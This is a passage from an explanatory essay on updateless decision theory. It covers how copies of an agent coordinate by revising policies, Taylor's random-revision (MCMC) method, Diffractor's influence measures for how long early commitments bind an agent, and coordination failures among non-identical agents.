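|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | "1" | B | A | $10 |
| "2" | "2" | A | B | $10 |
| "1" | "2" | B | B | $0 |
| "2" | "1" | A | A | $0 |

If each copy started with its own number, they would fail, as the third row shows, so the order of revision must not depend on which number a copy observes. The copies still have to coordinate in advance, but on a procedure for improving a policy, which is much smaller than a list of all policies. With two numbers, this saves no computation, since one pass takes four evaluations and there are only four policies, but with ten numbers, one pass takes 20 evaluations and there are 1,024 policies.

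A shared estimate can also replace an agreed order. If both copies think copy 1 is 51% likely to take A and copy 2 is 49% likely to, the slope favours A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, and they win immediately. But if copy 2 has the percentages reversed, both take A.

The order of revision can also determine how good the final policy is. Suppose an agent facing the $10-or-$20 question starts with the policy "$20 on heads, $10 on tails", which earns nothing. If it revises its answer for heads first, it changes that answer to "$10" and then stays with "$10" on both. If it revises its answer for tails first, it changes that answer to "$20" and earns twice as much.

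### Revising at random

Jessica Taylor found a way for agents to escape inferior local optima while changing only one answer at a time. The method, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), explores a large set of options by making random changes and favouring the better ones. Taylor describes it for players with the same payoffs, so it applies to an agent treated as a set of players, one for each observation.

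The players start with random actions and go through many practice rounds. In each round, a shared random number picks one player. With probability

e<sup>−α(V − V<sub>min</sub>)</sup>,

that player draws a new action at random, which may be the same as the old one. Otherwise, the player keeps the old action. V is the value of the current policy, V<sub>min</sub> is the lowest possible value, and α is a positive number that determines how strongly the players hold on to good policies. The better the current policy is, the less likely they are to leave it.

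Taylor proves that, in the long run, the share of time the players spend at each policy is proportional to e<sup>αV</sup>. If α is large enough, the average payoff comes as close as we like to the best possible, even though no player ever considers changing two actions together.

In the $10-or-$20 question, the players can move from both answering "$10" to both answering "$20" only by passing through a policy that pays nothing. A higher α improves the long-run average but makes them less willing to take that risk.

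| α (per dollar) | Long-run average V | Average rounds to get from two "$10" answers to two "$20" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $18.22 | 34 |
| 0.5 | $19.93 | 598 |
| 1 | $20.00 (rounded) | About 88,000 |

A commenter pointed out that a high α would make the method slow to find the best outcome. Taylor replied that the aim was to solve the theoretical problem, and that a correct theory would be valuable even if it took exponential time to run. In the environment that rewards only one of 2.1 billion policies, the players would change their answers aimlessly for billions of rounds before finding the right policy. Taylor's method guarantees a nearly optimal result eventually, while UDT1.01 guarantees less but could give an answer much sooner.

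Dai's copies could use Taylor's method by simulating the practice rounds before they use their copy numbers. They would need to use the same random numbers and stop after the same round. If copy 2 ran more rounds than copy 1, it might take its action from a different winning policy.

### Can an early commitment bind an agent forever?

Diffractor proposes *influence measures* to work out how long a bad prior can bind an updateless agent. The influence of one decision point on another is how much switching the action at the first would change the probability of the next observation at the second. For a given decision point, an influence measure gives the influence of every decision point that could affect it.

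In transparent Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, switching from two-boxing to one-boxing when the box is full raises the chance of seeing a full one from 1% to 99%, so that choice has an influence of 0.98 on the first observation. The predictor ignores what the agent would do when the box is empty, so that choice has an influence of 0.

Diffractor suggests comparing a decision's influence on the start with the probability that the agent will reach that decision. If the probability is much higher, the agent will tend to act based on ordinary consequences. If the influence is higher, it will tend to act to affect the start.

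This is only a rough guide because it ignores the stakes. An agent that one-boxes finds the box full with probability 0.99, slightly more than its influence of 0.98 on whether the box is full. Two-boxing when the box is full would gain $1,000 with probability 0.99, or $990 on average, but it would also lower the chance of a full box by 0.98, which would cost $980,000 on average. The loss is almost 1,000 times the gain, even though the probability is higher than the influence.

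The comparison is more useful over long periods. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin toss every day. Its prior includes a world that rewards it at the start for being disposed to follow a fixed routine forever, whatever it sees. Each day's choice has an influence of 0.1 on the reward. The probability of any particular series of tosses is 0.125 after three days and 0.0625 after four, which is less than 0.1. From then on, the influence is always greater than the probability, so the agent may follow the routine forever, no matter how much it learns.

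If the influence instead fell by three-quarters with each toss while the probability halved, the ratio of influence to probability would approach zero. Diffractor's test is whether the average of this ratio over time falls to zero along every infinite series of observations. If it does, the agent will defer to any given early commitment in a shrinking share of its decisions.

If the environment is locally affine and gives valid probabilities for every policy, the influences on any one observation can't add up to more than 1. For example, if each of 31 decisions had an influence of 0.1, switching all of them in the right direction would change a probability by 3.1, which is impossible.

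This also limits how often the agent should expect to defer. By the rule of thumb, it defers only at decision points that are less probable than their influence. The probabilities of these points add up to less than the total influence, so the agent expects to defer to the start at most once on average. A belief that no evidence can overturn could then constrain the agent only to a limited extent. But most of the influence might be on one very unlikely series, such as an endless run of heads, and an agent that saw only heads could still be bound forever.

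Diffractor presents these conditions as tests for future designs. They let us ask precisely whether an agent will outgrow its early mistakes, but they don't by themselves show that UDT1.01 will.

### When copies believe different things

Copies may also disagree about how their actions affect the world. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, Diffractor considers agents that have to learn this as they go, and warns that versions of the agent with different observations could work against each other. For example, suppose Dai's copies both start with "A on both numbers" and revise the answer for "2" first, but copy 2 has wrongly concluded that the prize is for matching. Copy 1 expects copy 2 to switch to B, so it takes A. Copy 2 sees no reason to switch, so it also takes A.

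Copies could coordinate by letting an earlier version of the agent decide everything, but later versions know more. Suppose two actions each look worth 5 today, and tomorrow the agent will learn which is worth 10 and which is worth nothing. Choosing today gives 5 on average, while waiting gives 10. The argument for waiting fails if an opponent can see a commitment the agent makes today but can't predict what it will do tomorrow. It also fails if the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong.

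Diffractor's answer is to use different beliefs for different effects of an action:

- For effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on its own past, it uses the beliefs of the past self that those effects reach. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, this is the self in the desert.
- For effects in possibilities that didn't happen, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that didn't yet know which possibility was real. In counterfactual mugging, this is the self just before it saw the coin.

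UDT1.01 also corrects for cases where an early commitment has an advantage that the later self would overlook. None of these rules is absolute. For example, an agent might break a promise it made when one life was at stake if it later discovered that keeping the promise would endanger the world.

This approach also reduces how much the agent needs to keep track of. Describing how each of 31 decisions affects what happens at every other decision point would take about 31 × 31, or 961, numbers. If an earlier self estimates only how each later decision affects its own expected utility, it needs about 31. For instance, it can learn that keeping secrets tends to help without working out exactly when it does. The number of estimates still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Grouping similar situations could reduce it much further, but Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to do this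 and remains somewhat confused about when an agent should defer to its past.

### Agents that aren't copies

Slepnev's argument in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* would extend coordination to agents with different algorithms, as long as they have the same utility function. The best joint policy is an equilibrium, so he suggested an agent could do its part in that policy without assuming the others use UDT. He thought this made the idea usable in everyday life, because nobody would have to prove detailed theorems about other people's minds.

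A commenter objected that doing your part isn't always best if the others don't do theirs. In the game where Alice and Bob get $200 if they both press button 2 and $100 if they both press button 1, Alice should press button 1 if she knows that Bob will. Slepnev accepted that it was more accurate to say players are *justified in assuming* the others will follow the best policy, but he remained unsure about the whole idea.

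Players who aren't copies also have no guaranteed way to break ties. Slepnev proposed that everyone follow the simplest of the best equilibria, but players may disagree about which is simplest. In Dai's game, if one player considers "A on 1, B on 2" simpler and the other prefers the reverse, they get nothing. *Coordination Issues in Cooperative Decentralized Decision Problems* describes this as a problem of selecting among several equally good equilibria. It proposes a rule for symmetric games that reward players for acting alike, whereas Dai's game rewards them for acting differently. A comment on *Distributed vs centralized agents* points out that agents with the same values don't necessarily trust each other and can still get stuck in coordination traps.

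Players who want different things also have a reason to cheat. Slepnev thought it sensible that his argument leaves out the Prisoner's Dilemma, because his solution doesn't protect against cheating and only games with shared goals need no such protection.

Taylor's random revisions also fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player is more likely to draw a new action when their *own* payoff is low. A lone cooperator gets nothing and soon switches to defecting, while a lone defector gets the highest payoff and rarely switches. With α = 2 and the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein's version of the game, the players both defect about 55 times as often as they both cooperate.

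Myatt and Wallace (2005) found a similar pattern in games where each player's payoff combines a private part, which depends only on their own action, with a public part that everyone shares. Players revise their choices at random but favour better ones. In the long run, their behaviour reflects the private rather than the social benefits of contributing. Suppose each of ten neighbours can spend $3 on something worth $1 to each of the ten. Each contribution creates $10 of benefits, but the contributor gets back only $1, so the neighbours will usually contribute little.

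Slepnev hoped to include games in which some of the players can guarantee the best outcome for themselves by working together. A counterexample came up in the discussion of Taylor's method. Three people vote on which of them will die, and all three die if the vote is tied. Any two can save themselves by voting for the third, but nothing in the game determines which two should do so.

Even when a method treats the players equally, one of them may gain by ignoring it. In Dai's game for two agents with different preferences, one good outcome gives them 4 and 5, and the other gives them 5 and 4. If both use Taylor's method with a high α, they spend almost all their time at the good outcomes, split equally between the two, so each averages about 4.5. But if one of them always plays D, the other will soon try C, get 4, and rarely switch back. The player who always plays D then gets nearly 5, so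 each has a reason to abandon the method if the other is using it. If both always play D, they get nothing.
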